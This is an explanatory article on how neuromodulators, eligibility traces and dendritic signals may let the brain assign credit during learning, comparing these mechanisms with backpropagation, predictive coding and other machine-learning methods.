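Most fast signalling in the brain uses glutamate, which excites the receiving cell, or GABA, which inhibits it. Both open channels in the cell's membrane and have their main effect within milliseconds. Other chemical signals, called neuromodulators, have more complicated effects, according to *Meta-Learning*, a textbook chapter from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). Small groups of cells deep in the brain make neuromodulators and send long fibres to much of the rest of the brain.

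Noradrenaline is one example of this broad release. Most of it comes from the locus coeruleus, a cluster of brainstem cells that takes up about 0.13 cubic millimetres in a mouse. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, Su, Kosillo and colleagues (2026) traced 132 of these cells in full and found that they averaged 34 centimetres of fibre each, several times the length of the mouse.

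Neuromodulators tend to act slowly, because most of their receptors start a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell instead of opening an ion channel. The effect depends on which receptor the cell has. For example, some noradrenaline receptors strengthen a circuit's activity and others weaken it.

### The three-factor rule

Hebb's rule has two factors, activity before the synapse and activity after it. That leaves out whether the result was any good, which the animal may not learn until a second or more later. In a three-factor rule, joint activity only marks the synapse as ready to change, and a chemical signal then makes the change. Theorists call the mark an eligibility trace. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as two equations:

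de/dt = η f(x) g(y) − e/τ

dw/dt = e × M

In the first equation, e is the eligibility trace, x is the activity of the sending neuron and y is the state of the receiving one. The functions f and g determine how x and y together affect the trace, η sets how fast it builds up, and τ sets how long it lasts. In the second equation, w is the strength of the synapse and M is the third factor, such as how far dopamine is above or below its usual level.

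Suppose joint activity leaves a trace of 1 and τ is one second. After one second, the trace has decayed to 0.37. A brief pulse of dopamine of total strength 0.5 would then strengthen the synapse by 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.18, and a dip of the same size would weaken it by the same amount. After four seconds, the trace is 0.018 and the same pulse has almost no effect. Without a pulse or a dip, the synapse doesn't change.

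The trace has to last about as long as an action takes to produce its result. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who grasps a bottle on the third try. A trace much shorter than a second would be gone before the milk arrived, while a much longer one would let the reward strengthen the two failed attempts almost as much as the successful one. Theorists used this reasoning to predict a trace of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds before anyone had measured one in a mammal.

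Yagishita and colleagues (2014), in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity of dendritic spines*, found a trace of about that length. They studied single spines, the tiny bumps on dendrites that receive most excitatory synapses, on neurons in the nucleus accumbens. They released glutamate at a spine, made the receiving neuron fire just afterwards, and repeated the pairing ten times in one second. They also used light to trigger dopamine release at different moments. The spine grew, and its synapse became stronger, only if dopamine came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the glutamate input began. Dopamine that came a second before the pairing, or five seconds after it started, had no effect. The team attributed the limit to an enzyme, protein kinase A, which dopamine activated in the thin outer dendrites only within this window.

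The length of the trace and the chemical that acts on it vary between brain regions. Gerstner and colleagues review experiments on slices of cortex in which firing in the order that normally strengthens a synapse left a trace lasting 5 to 10 seconds. Noradrenaline converted that trace into strengthening. The reverse order left a trace of about 3 seconds, which serotonin converted into weakening. Dopamine helped to strengthen synapses in frontal cortex but had no effect in visual cortex. In the hippocampus, dopamine could turn weakening into strengthening even when it arrived a minute late.

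Eligibility traces have a direct algorithmic analogue in reinforcement learning. Some temporal-difference methods keep a fading record of recent states and actions, and each error updates every one of them in proportion to how much of its record remains. LLM training solves the same problem by storing every unit's activity until the computer has calculated the error, so no weight needs its own trace.

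### Doya's four pairings

Learning algorithms have settings that programmers usually choose by hand. In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya, then at ATR, a Japanese research institute, observed that most learning robots worked only in the laboratory, while even primitive animals adjust to unpredictable surroundings without help. He suspected that neuromodulators adjust such settings in animals, and in 2002 he proposed a specific role for each of the four neuromodulators.

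| Chemical | Quantity in the algorithm | What a higher value does |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | Raises the estimated value of what came before |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Makes distant rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Makes choices less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | Gives recent outcomes more weight |

A higher learning rate makes learning faster but less stable. At a rate of 0.1, a learner's estimate is in effect an average over about the last ten outcomes, while at a rate near 1 it reflects little but the latest. The rate should fall steadily with experience if the world never changes, but in a changing world a learner whose rate has fallen too far is stuck with old estimates.

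The best discount factor, γ, depends on how far off the goal is. As a rule of thumb, γ should be about 1 − 1/n for a goal n steps away, which is 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. Setting γ very close to 1 requires long-range predictions, which take longer to learn.

The inverse temperature, β, controls how much a learner explores. Under the usual formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the option's estimated value. If one restaurant has a value of 1 and another 0.5, a diner with β at 0 picks each half the time. The diner picks the better one 73% of the time with β at 2, and 99% of the time with β at 10. A low β makes sense when the estimates may be wrong, because the diner will sometimes try the lower-valued restaurant and might find that it has improved.

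The pairing of dopamine with reward prediction error is the best supported, with the qualifications already described. The other three have done less well.

### Serotonin and waiting

The first evidence for serotonin as the discount factor came from animals. The OIST chapter describes recordings in which serotonin neurons fired more while rats waited for food or water, and later experiments in which activating those neurons made animals more willing to wait.

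Drug studies in people point the same way, though weakly. *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans* (Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) combined 107 placebo-controlled studies of healthy volunteers. Raising serotonin reduced the discounting of delayed rewards by 0.35 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.67, so the true effect may be close to zero. Raising dopamine also reduced discounting, by 0.08. Raising serotonin improved learning from punishment by 0.32, which Doya's pairing does not predict. That result fits better with the rival proposal in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (Daw, Kakade and Dayan, 2002).

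Other findings suggest that serotonin has further roles. Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues (2026), in *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy*, had people accept or reject a series of opportunities for reward. People were choosier when the average opportunity was better, which is the better strategy. Activity in the dorsal raphe nucleus, an important source of serotonin, tracked these changes in policy, while activity in the other neuromodulatory nuclei did not. *Meta-Learning* cites evidence that serotonin helps to set the learning rate, a role Doya had assigned to acetylcholine.

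Serotonin may also have no single discount factor to set, because dopamine neurons differ in how steeply they discount. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* attributes the discount factor to the wiring of the dopamine circuit. A brief input to that circuit causes a rise and then a fall in dopamine activity, and the ratio of the two determines the discount factor. Serotonin might still shift that ratio, but that would be a smaller role than Doya proposed.

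### Noradrenaline and random choice

Noradrenaline has some of the clearest recent support for a role in learning. In *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning*, O'Callaghan, Hezemans and colleagues (2025) studied 19 people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the noradrenaline system as well as the dopamine system. On separate days, each person took a placebo and a single dose of atomoxetine, a drug that raises noradrenaline levels. They had to learn by trial and error which of two pictures was more likely to win 50 pence, or to avoid losing it.

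When people were playing to win, the drug raised the estimated β from 2.7 to 8.7. The learning rate did not clearly change, so the drug affected the setting that Doya's theory specifies. But the share of correct choices rose only from 63% to 66%, which could easily be chance. When people were avoiding losses, it rose more, from 57% to 67%, but the change in β was less certain.

The direction of the effect is also disputed. Short bursts of noradrenaline seem to accompany focused, consistent choices, while a high steady level seems to accompany distraction and exploration. Researchers often use pupil size as a rough measure of the steady level. Atomoxetine enlarged the patients' pupils but made their choices more consistent, which O'Callaghan and colleagues see as a challenge to that simple account.

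Noradrenaline affects more than choice. Su and colleagues recorded from identified noradrenaline neurons while mice chose between two tubes whose chances of giving water kept changing. Neurons that send fibres to the cortex were active when the mice switched tubes, and they also carried reward prediction errors, which Doya had assigned to dopamine. Brink, Lui and Corbit (2025), in *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning*, report that suppressing the locus coeruleus impaired learning from rewards that were smaller than expected. *Beyond reward learning deficits*, a paper on early psychosis, cites work in mice linking dopamine to choice as well as learning, in which drugs that raised or lowered dopamine activity changed how random the animals' choices were.

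### Acetylcholine and the speed of learning

In the nucleus accumbens, acetylcholine seems to be linked to the learning rate. *Accumbal acetylcholine signals associative salience during learning* reports that acetylcholine dipped when an animal met a cue that had become relevant, either because it predicted the outcome well or because its meaning was uncertain. The dips persisted after the cue had lost its value, so they did not simply track reward. The data fit a model in which the dips reflected how fast the animal should learn about the cue.

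Results from the prefrontal cortex are harder to interpret. In *Acetylcholine modulates prefrontal outcome coding during threat learning under uncertainty*, mice chose between a path with a 75% chance of an air puff and one with a 25% chance. Normal mice came to prefer the safer path. When researchers activated the acetylcholine fibres at every puff, mice did not develop this preference, although the same treatment did not impair learning when the threat was certain. A learning rate that was too high would have this effect, because the animal would overreact to each chance puff. But the treatment also changed how prefrontal neurons represented prediction errors, so the learning rate may not be the cause.

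Acetylcholine also affects choice. In *Spatially heterogeneous acetylcholine dynamics in the striatum promote behavioral flexibility*, Sarpong, Pass and colleagues (2025) found that when mice unexpectedly received no reward, acetylcholine rose across much of the upper striatum, and the rise predicted a switch to the other option. Other chemicals affect the speed of learning too. In *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance*, methamphetamine, which acts mainly on dopamine and noradrenaline, helped people adjust how much they learned from each error, especially those who had done moderately badly without it.

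The learning rate consists of more than one setting. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens and colleagues (2026) had 50 people play a game in which they dropped a cage to catch crabs at six locations around an island. At two locations, the crabs could gather almost anywhere but stayed close to their gathering point, so players did best to move the cage most of the way to the latest sighting. At two others, the crabs gathered within a narrower area but strayed farther from the gathering point, so players did best to move the cage only a small part of the way. The team made the first error about the same size at every location, so any difference in how far people then moved the cage had to come from memory of the location.

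People moved the cage further, relative to their error, where sightings were more reliable. A second experiment, which scanned the brains of 53 people, confirmed this and found that the difference grew with practice. Within each visit, people also adjusted their learning rate from one catch to the next. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, gradually came to reflect the rate each location required. The study did not measure any neuromodulator. Acetylcholine could still set the learning rate, but the brain would have to retrieve the right rate for each place from memory.

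Together, these results support Doya's idea that brains adjust all of these quantities, but not his idea that each has its own chemical. His later review, *Modulators of decision making* (2008), already listed studies linking the discounting of delayed rewards to serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline.

### Counterparts in machine learning

AI developers adjust the same settings by other means. They usually set the learning rate with a schedule that raises it over the first steps of training and lowers it later. For the randomness of choice, the algorithm can be exactly the same. An LLM can pick its next token with the formula given above for β, and the developer or user sets the "temperature", which equals 1/β.

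Adaptive optimisers tune the step size separately for each weight. Adam, the best known, keeps a running average of each weight's recent slopes and another of their squares, then divides the first by the square root of the second. If a weight's slope stays at 1, the result is 1 and the weight moves by a full step. If the slope keeps flipping between 1 and −1, the first average is close to 0 and the weight hardly moves. Simoens and colleagues compare this with how people adjust their learning rates. Adam solves a similar problem, since in both cases unreliable evidence leads to less learning, but it adjusts every weight separately and keeps no record of different situations.

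Gating is closer to the way neuromodulators change how strongly neurons respond. A gated network multiplies some of its internal signals by numbers, often between 0 and 1, that it calculates from its input. The OIST chapter describes a gated network trained on many versions of a gambling task. After training, it could adapt to new odds without changing its weights, because its internal activity kept track of recent wins and losses. A network can therefore have some of the flexibility that Doya attributed to neuromodulators without a separate chemical signal.

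None of these methods depends on the state of a body. Noradrenaline neurons help control waking and the response to stress, and dopamine neurons react more strongly to food cues when an animal is hungry, as *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* notes. An animal can therefore learn different things from the same experience, depending on its bodily state. Luksys, Sandi and Gerstner modelled this in 2008 with a small neural network that set a simulated mouse's learning rate, exploration and discounting from inputs that included stress. An LLM in training has no variables like hunger or stress, and its learning-rate schedule doesn't depend on the text it is being trained on.

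In *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, Lee, Liebana and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying Doya's scheme improves an artificial learner. The learner, a group of simple value estimators, chose among five gambles whose payouts occasionally changed without warning. Disagreement among the estimators, E, measured how much the learner still had to find out, and the spread of the rewards, A, measured how much the rewards varied by chance. The team set the learning rate, standing in for acetylcholine, to E/(E + A), and β, standing in for noradrenaline, to 1/E averaged over the options.

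Suppose A is 1 and E jumps to 4 for every option after the payouts change. The learning rate becomes 0.8 and β becomes 0.25, so the learner revises its estimates quickly and chooses almost at random. Once E falls to 0.1, the learning rate is 0.09 and β is 10, so the learner mostly sticks with the best option.

Over 210 runs, this learner lost less reward in total than two standard methods: Discounted-UCB, which favours options whose value is uncertain, and a learner that used the ordinary formula for β. The advantage grew with the number of changes, although the learner did worse than the others just after each one. Versions that received the true uncertainties instead of estimating them did better still. The gain is real, but the problem was very small. The learner stored one value per option and was not a deep network. Lee and colleagues proposed a deep version but did not test it.

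### Does the chemistry matter, or only the signal?

Some people think AI is missing something that the brain's biology provides. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's great variety of cells could show how to improve AI. A stronger view is that intelligence needs a body, including its hormones. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how AI might be built on the brain's principles, replies that if hormonal signals turn out to be necessary, programmers can write virtual ones.

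Byrnes is right in principle. In the three-factor rule, M is a number, and the arithmetic is the same whether it represents a concentration of dopamine or a value in computer memory. If chemistry matters only through such numbers, it belongs to Marr's physical level and a designer can replace it. It is harder to find out what the numbers should depend on and what each one should do in each place. Byrnes argues in *Dopamine-supervised learning in mammals & fruit flies* that dopamine drives trial-and-error learning in some parts of the brain and supplies a correction for one particular output in others. Su and colleagues found that most noradrenaline neurons serve mainly one part of the nervous system, such as the cortex or the spinal cord, so noradrenaline can be released in different places at different times. A single virtual hormone with one effect everywhere would leave out these differences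 in function and timing.

The way these chemicals travel may also have shaped the brain's learning algorithm. A chemical that spreads through a region gives thousands of synapses roughly the same value, and each synapse needs its own eligibility trace because the chemical arrives late. A computer has neither limitation, so a designer who copied the shared signal and the traces might be copying a workaround. Gerstner and colleagues point out that backpropagation also fits the three-factor form if M differs for every neuron and is calculated from the errors in the next layer. A chemical released over a wide area could not deliver a separate value to each neuron, so a brain that used such values would need precise wiring to carry them back from the output.

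## Could the brain be doing something like backpropagation?

Backpropagation calculates a separate correction for every weight in an artificial network. Nobody has found a brain circuit that does this calculation, and living neurons seem unable to meet several of its requirements. But theorists have shown that a network can learn well without meeting the strictest of them, and a recent experiment in mice found that some signals in the cortex differ between neurons according to each neuron's contribution to a task. The brain may therefore approximate backpropagation, though other procedures could also explain the evidence so far.

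### Credit assignment in a three-layer network

Suppose one input neuron connects to two hidden neurons (those between input and output), which both connect to one output neuron. The input is 1 and both weights leading from it are 1, so each hidden neuron has an activity of 1. The first excites the output neuron with a weight of 2, and the second inhibits it with a weight of −1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. The target is 2, so the error (here, the target minus the output) is 1.

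Backpropagation multiplies this error by each hidden neuron's outgoing weight, which gives 2 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weight into the first rises to 1.2 and the weight into the second falls to 0.9. The output becomes 2 × 1.2 − 0.9 = 1.5. If both neurons had received only the error, as they might from a chemical released over the whole region, both weights would have risen to 1.1, and the output would have risen only to 1.1. The weight into the second neuron would have changed in the wrong direction, because the shared signal doesn't reflect that this neuron inhibits the output.

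A network can still learn from a shared signal if its neurons vary their activity at random and the network reinforces the variations that precede good results. But in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) point out that this kind of learning slows greatly as networks grow. The more neurons contribute to an outcome, the noisier the estimate of any one neuron's share.

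### Biological objections

The oldest objection is that the changes to synapses on the hidden neurons depend on the strengths of synapses elsewhere, on the output neuron (2 and −1 in the example). Theorists call this the weight transport problem. Chemical messages travel back along nerve fibres, but Lillicrap and colleagues cite evidence that they are orders of magnitude too slow. A second set of connections could carry the errors back, and the cortex has many connections that run in both directions. But exact backpropagation would require each feedback synapse to be as strong as its forward partner, and neuroscientists do not believe the brain's wiring is that precise.

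Errors can also be positive or negative, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. It can signal a negative error by firing below its usual rate, as dopamine neurons do, but a neuron that is normally almost silent cannot lower its rate much. Most neurons also either excite or inhibit the cells they contact, so reversing the sign of a message requires an extra cell. This objection is weaker, because a circuit could use separate groups of neurons for positive and negative errors. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) cites work in which artificial networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units learned as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that the inhibition kept the signals centred and on a standard scale.

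Timing is another difficulty. A computer runs the network forward, then sends errors backward without disturbing the activity it has just calculated. A brain has no obvious pause for a backward pass. New input keeps arriving, and feedback from later areas changes how earlier neurons fire, so a neuron would have to keep the error separate from the input it is processing.

The last objection is that each correction depends on how active the sending neuron was when the network produced its output, so the brain would have to keep a record of that activity until the error arrives. An eligibility trace, the fading mark at a synapse in the three-factor rule, could hold that record for about a second. It is less clear how a brain could assign credit across a long sequence, which a computer can do by working back through its stored record of every step.

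Backpropagation also needs a target, and animals rarely have a teacher who supplies the right answer. Lillicrap and colleagues reply that the brain can get errors by comparing what it expected with what it perceived. LLMs get their errors the same way in pretraining.

### Random feedback weights

Lillicrap and colleagues avoided weight transport with a simple algorithm called feedback alignment. It sends errors back through fixed random weights, while the output weights learn as they would under backpropagation.

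If the feedback weights in the example are 1 and 0.5 instead of 2 and −1, the weights into the hidden neurons rise to 1.1 and 1.05, and the output becomes 2.2 − 1.05 = 1.15. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the error still falls. In a simple network like this one, the error falls whenever the teaching signals, treated as a direction in space, lie within 90° of those that backpropagation would send. Here the angle is about 53°.

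Random feedback weights are as likely to be more than 90° from the forward weights as less, so the method works only because the forward weights gradually come to match the feedback. Suppose the weights into two hidden neurons start at 0 and the feedback weights are 1 and −2. An error of 1 then changes the incoming weights so that the hidden neurons' activity is in the ratio 1 to −2. Each output weight changes in proportion to the error times the activity of the hidden neuron it comes from, so the output weights also move in the ratio 1 to −2. If the error is negative, the hidden activity changes sign too, so the output weights still move in the same direction.

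On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of the images and backpropagation 2.4%, averaged over 20 runs. Feedback alignment's error rate was only 2.4% after the team randomly removed half of the forward and half of the feedback connections. The angle between the two algorithms' teaching signals began near 90° and soon shrank, but never reached zero.

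Random feedback works much worse in deeper networks. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026), Lin, Fan and colleagues tested a version that sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, random feedback was about 10 percentage points less accurate than backpropagation in two fairly shallow networks. In a 32-layer network, it was 60.6% accurate, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation. With a hundred categories, the scores were 15.2% and 68.0%.

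The team's explanation is that fixed feedback doesn't adjust to the network's current activity. How much a hidden unit affects the output depends on which later units are active, so backpropagation's feedback changes with every picture. Lin and colleagues replaced the random weights at each layer with a small network that learns to predict the answer from that layer's activity, and took the feedback from its slopes. In the 32-layer network, this raised the scores to 81.5% and 50.5%. But calculating slopes through a small network itself takes a short run of backpropagation, which makes the method somewhat less biologically plausible.

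### Teaching signals in dendrites

Each pyramidal neuron in the cortex has short basal dendrites around its cell body and a long apical dendrite that ends in a spreading tuft. Input from earlier areas arrives mostly near the cell body, while feedback from other areas arrives in the tuft. Several theorists have therefore proposed that teaching signals reach the apical dendrite while the cell body keeps processing its input. The neuron would then separate the two signals by location, whereas a computer separates them by running the forward and backward passes at different times. Inhibitory cells could control when learning happens. Etter describes one type that blocks activity in the apical dendrite and another that lifts the block by inhibiting the first.

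This idea is hard to test because in an ordinary task nobody knows whether a particular neuron should fire more or less. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by designing a task in which they chose which neurons should fire more and which should fire less. Six mice watched a striped pattern that rotated according to the activity of two groups of four or five neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain. One group turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle, and the other turned it away. The mice learned the task within a week, according to the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*.

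A single broadcast error would affect the dendrites of both groups in the same way, while neuron-specific errors would affect them in opposite ways. For each burst of activity, the team measured whether the signal in the distant dendrite was stronger or weaker than expected from the signal near the cell body. While the error was shrinking, dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the harmful ones. The pattern reversed while the error was growing, and it appeared in all six mice. When the team activated inhibitory cells that suppress the apical dendrites in other mice, the difference between the groups disappeared and the mice learned less well.

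This is the best evidence so far that the cortex sends individual neurons their own teaching signals, although the signals were faint. The team could predict from the dendritic measurements whether a trial was about to succeed with only 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas standard backpropagation sends the error itself. Activating the inhibitory cells also made the neurons active less often, which might itself have impaired learning. Francioni and colleagues do not know where the signals come from, or whether the signals change synapses or only guide the neurons' activity at the time. Because the recorded neurons controlled the pattern directly, the experiment could not show that errors travel back through several layers.

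Another result fits the idea that the tuft has a role in learning. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, mice sometimes had to correct a lick aimed at the wrong port. Tuft activity was strong specifically around these corrections and peaked about 200 milliseconds after the tongue reached the second port. This activity came too late to have caused the movement, but it could help change the synapses responsible for the mistake.

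There is also direct evidence that synapses on different dendrites of one neuron follow different rules. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. Synapses on basal dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, much as Hebb's rule predicts. Those on apical dendrites tended to strengthen if they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When the team blocked the neuron's spikes, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical ones were unaffected.

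The UC San Diego study found what kinds of activity predict when a synapse will strengthen, but it did not identify an error signal. Its results make it less likely that one rule, whether Hebb's or an approximation to backpropagation, covers every synapse on a neuron. In the university's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns*, Komiyama says that the work "fundamentally changes" how we understand the brain's solution to credit assignment, which goes further than the data.

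### Changes that span several seconds

In the hippocampus, some synapses can still respond to a teaching signal that arrives late. Many neurons there are place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. A silent neuron can become a place cell after a plateau potential, a long surge of voltage that begins in its dendrites. Experimenters recorded this change in 27 neurons of mice running on a treadmill. The surge arose naturally in 7 neurons, and the experimenters triggered it in the other 20. Those 7 neurons became place cells after an average of only 1.4 laps with a surge.

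The surge strengthened inputs that had been active up to about three seconds before it or two seconds after it, even though those inputs had not made the neuron fire. In slices of hippocampus, pairing an input with a surge five times roughly tripled the strength of the synapses when the two coincided, and the effect was still measurable when the input came almost four seconds before the surge. Hebb's rule cannot explain this strengthening, because it requires the input to help make the neuron fire.

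Later work describes the rule in more detail. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that a surge strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones, so it can also move an existing place field, the location where the cell fires. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single hippocampal neurons at chosen points in a virtual environment, and the neurons came to represent those points stably.

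These findings weaken the objection that synapses cannot keep a record until a teaching signal arrives. The surge also occurs in one neuron at a time, so it could in principle be as specific as backpropagation's corrections. But the experiments did not test whether a neuron is more likely to have a surge after contributing to a mistake, and a theory based on error signals would need that evidence.

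### Predictive coding and prospective configuration

In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons signal the mismatches. The network reduces its total mismatch, which theorists call its energy, first by changing its activity and only then by changing its weights. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call this order prospective configuration and argue that the brain learns this way.

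In one example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. A small network can represent this with one input for the river, one hidden neuron, and one output each for sound and smell. If the input and all the weights are 1, both predictions are 1, but the correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell.

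With a step size of 0.1, backpropagation lowers two weights from 1 to 0.9: the one from the river to the hidden neuron and the one from the hidden neuron to the sound output. The next time the bear sees the river, its expectation of sound is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. But its expectation of salmon has also fallen, to 0.9, although that prediction was right.

Predictive coding takes three steps:

1. The input stays at 1, and the outputs take their correct values, 0 and 1.
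2. The hidden neuron's activity, h, settles at the value that minimises the energy, (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)². That value is about 0.67.
3. Each weight changes in proportion to the error at its far end times the activity at its near end. With a step size of 0.25, the weight into the hidden neuron falls to 0.92 and the weight to sound falls to 0.89, but the weight to smell rises to 1.06.

The expectation of sound again falls to 0.81, but the expectation of salmon falls only to 0.97. The hidden neuron became less active before any weight changed, so the network could detect that the salmon prediction was about to fall and compensate for it.

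In tests by Song and colleagues, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation in a 15-layer image classifier and forgot less when training alternated between two sets of clothing pictures. It also did better in a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The advantage was largest when the weights changed after every example, as an animal's synapses presumably must. AI developers usually average the corrections from many examples before changing the weights, which removes much of the erratic weight movement that puts backpropagation at a disadvantage.

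The team also compared the theory with earlier experiments on people. In one, people moved a stick while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. The experimenters later applied the "blue" force while the background was red. This changed how people moved the next time they saw blue, as if they had inferred from the force that they were in the blue situation. A small predictive coding network reproduced this effect. The same network trained with backpropagation did not, because the blue input was inactive and so its weights could not change.

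This is suggestive, but it does not show that the brain uses predictive coding. Song and colleagues fitted existing data, which statistical models of inference had already explained. The comparison also did not include a network trained with backpropagation that can infer a hidden situation through its internal activity, as the gated network in the gambling task did.

Predictive coding does not fully solve the weight transport problem either, because errors travel back through the same weights as predictions. Song and colleagues reply that forward and feedback weights that start out equal will stay equal, because both undergo the same changes. If they start out different, gradual decay of all synapses could remove the difference.

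This theory differs from backpropagation partly in degree. If the weights change after only the first few steps of settling, they change as they would under backpropagation. *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes a model that learns continuously, without a separate backward pass, and in which the strength of errors' push on activity can be adjusted. With a weak push the model learns as in backpropagation, and with a strong push it learns towards target activity. Experimenters could therefore help to determine which kind of learning the brain uses by measuring how much feedback changes neurons' activity before their synapses change.

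### How far the alternatives scale

A learning rule that explains how the brain learns should be able to train large networks on hard tasks. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, collected the best results for each family of rules. A common test is ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

| Learning rule | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
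|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror: trains the feedback weights to resemble the forward ones | ImageNet, 50-layer network | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Forward-Forward: trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% |
| Equilibrium propagation: compares settled activity with and without a small push towards the answer | CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | About 0.6 points higher |

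The Weight Mirror result shows that a network can learn feedback weights close enough to its forward weights that it does not need exact copies. Networks whose feedback weights match only the signs of the forward weights also come within a few percentage points of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. Weight transport is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject backpropagation as a model of the brain, although nobody has shown that the cortex learns its feedback weights this way.

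Deep networks have become much easier to train with predictive coding, but the method has not yet matched backpropagation on large tasks. Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, explain that the learning signal fades quickly as it moves away from the input and output, leaving the middle layers almost unchanged. They added direct connections from the output error to selected layers and trained networks of up to 128 layers on small pictures of digits and clothing. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, had reached the same depth on simple tasks by rescaling the network. Al Mubasher and Awad found no predictive coding results on full ImageNet or language modelling.

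Good results in small networks can be misleading. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) compares methods on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 categories, using networks with about five convolutional layers. A variant of Forward-Forward scored 35.7%, and a plain convolutional network scored 35.6%. But on full ImageNet, the best Forward-Forward result is 50 points behind.

Al Mubasher and Awad report that, as of August 2026, no strictly local rule had matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a language model comparable to GPT. They call a rule strictly local if it sends no error back through the network in any form. The rules that come close all send errors back, which is some reason to think the brain does so too. But the comparison favours backpropagation, because today's chips are built for the large, regular calculations it requires and handle scattered local updates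 poorly. Classifying labelled photographs is also quite unlike the learning that brains evolved to do.

### What each answer would mean

The claim that the brain "approximates gradients" is useful only if it specifies how close the match is and for which loss. Any rule that lowers a loss through small changes must, on average, move the weights within 90° of the direction that gradient descent would choose, so every such rule approximates gradients in some sense.

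If the brain turned out to use something close to backpropagation, brains and AI systems would have similar learning algorithms but different physical mechanisms. The learning rule would then be a poor explanation for why people need fewer examples than machines. Neuroscientists would also have more reason to use networks trained with backpropagation as models of the brain. Copying the brain's version would do little to make AI systems more capable, though it might save time and energy. Lin and colleagues note that layers can update in parallel when errors reach them directly, and that optical hardware can run this kind of feedback efficiently.

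If the brain uses something other than backpropagation, such as prospective configuration, then brains and artificial networks would share only the problem they solve. There might then be a better algorithm for AI builders to find, particularly for machines that must learn from one experience at a time without damaging what they already know. Builders would still have to make prospective configuration more efficient, because letting a network settle before every weight change takes a lot of computation on current computers. Song and colleagues point to faster versions and to analogue hardware that could do the settling physically.

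The answer may also differ between parts of the brain. The cortex could use neuron-specific errors while the hippocampus stores single events through plateau potentials and the striatum learns from dopamine. A designer copying the brain would then need several learning rules and the inborn wiring that determines where each one applies.

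## How much do genes supply before learning starts?

Any wiring a brain has before experience comes from the animal's genes and the way they guide its growth. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to supply rules for building them. Researchers disagree about what those rules produce. Some think the cortex starts without built-in knowledge, others that it contains specialised circuits from birth, and others that evolution has already done part of the cortex's learning. The evidence for a large inborn contribution is better outside the cortex, in the older structures that send it reward and other teaching signals.

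### The genome as a store of information

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares how much information the genome can hold with how much it would take to list the brain's connections. The human genome is a string of about 3 billion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries at most 2 bits of information, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

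A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, which makes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. A wiring list would have to identify the target neuron of every synapse. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, because 37 yes-or-no choices distinguish about 137 billion possibilities. The list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

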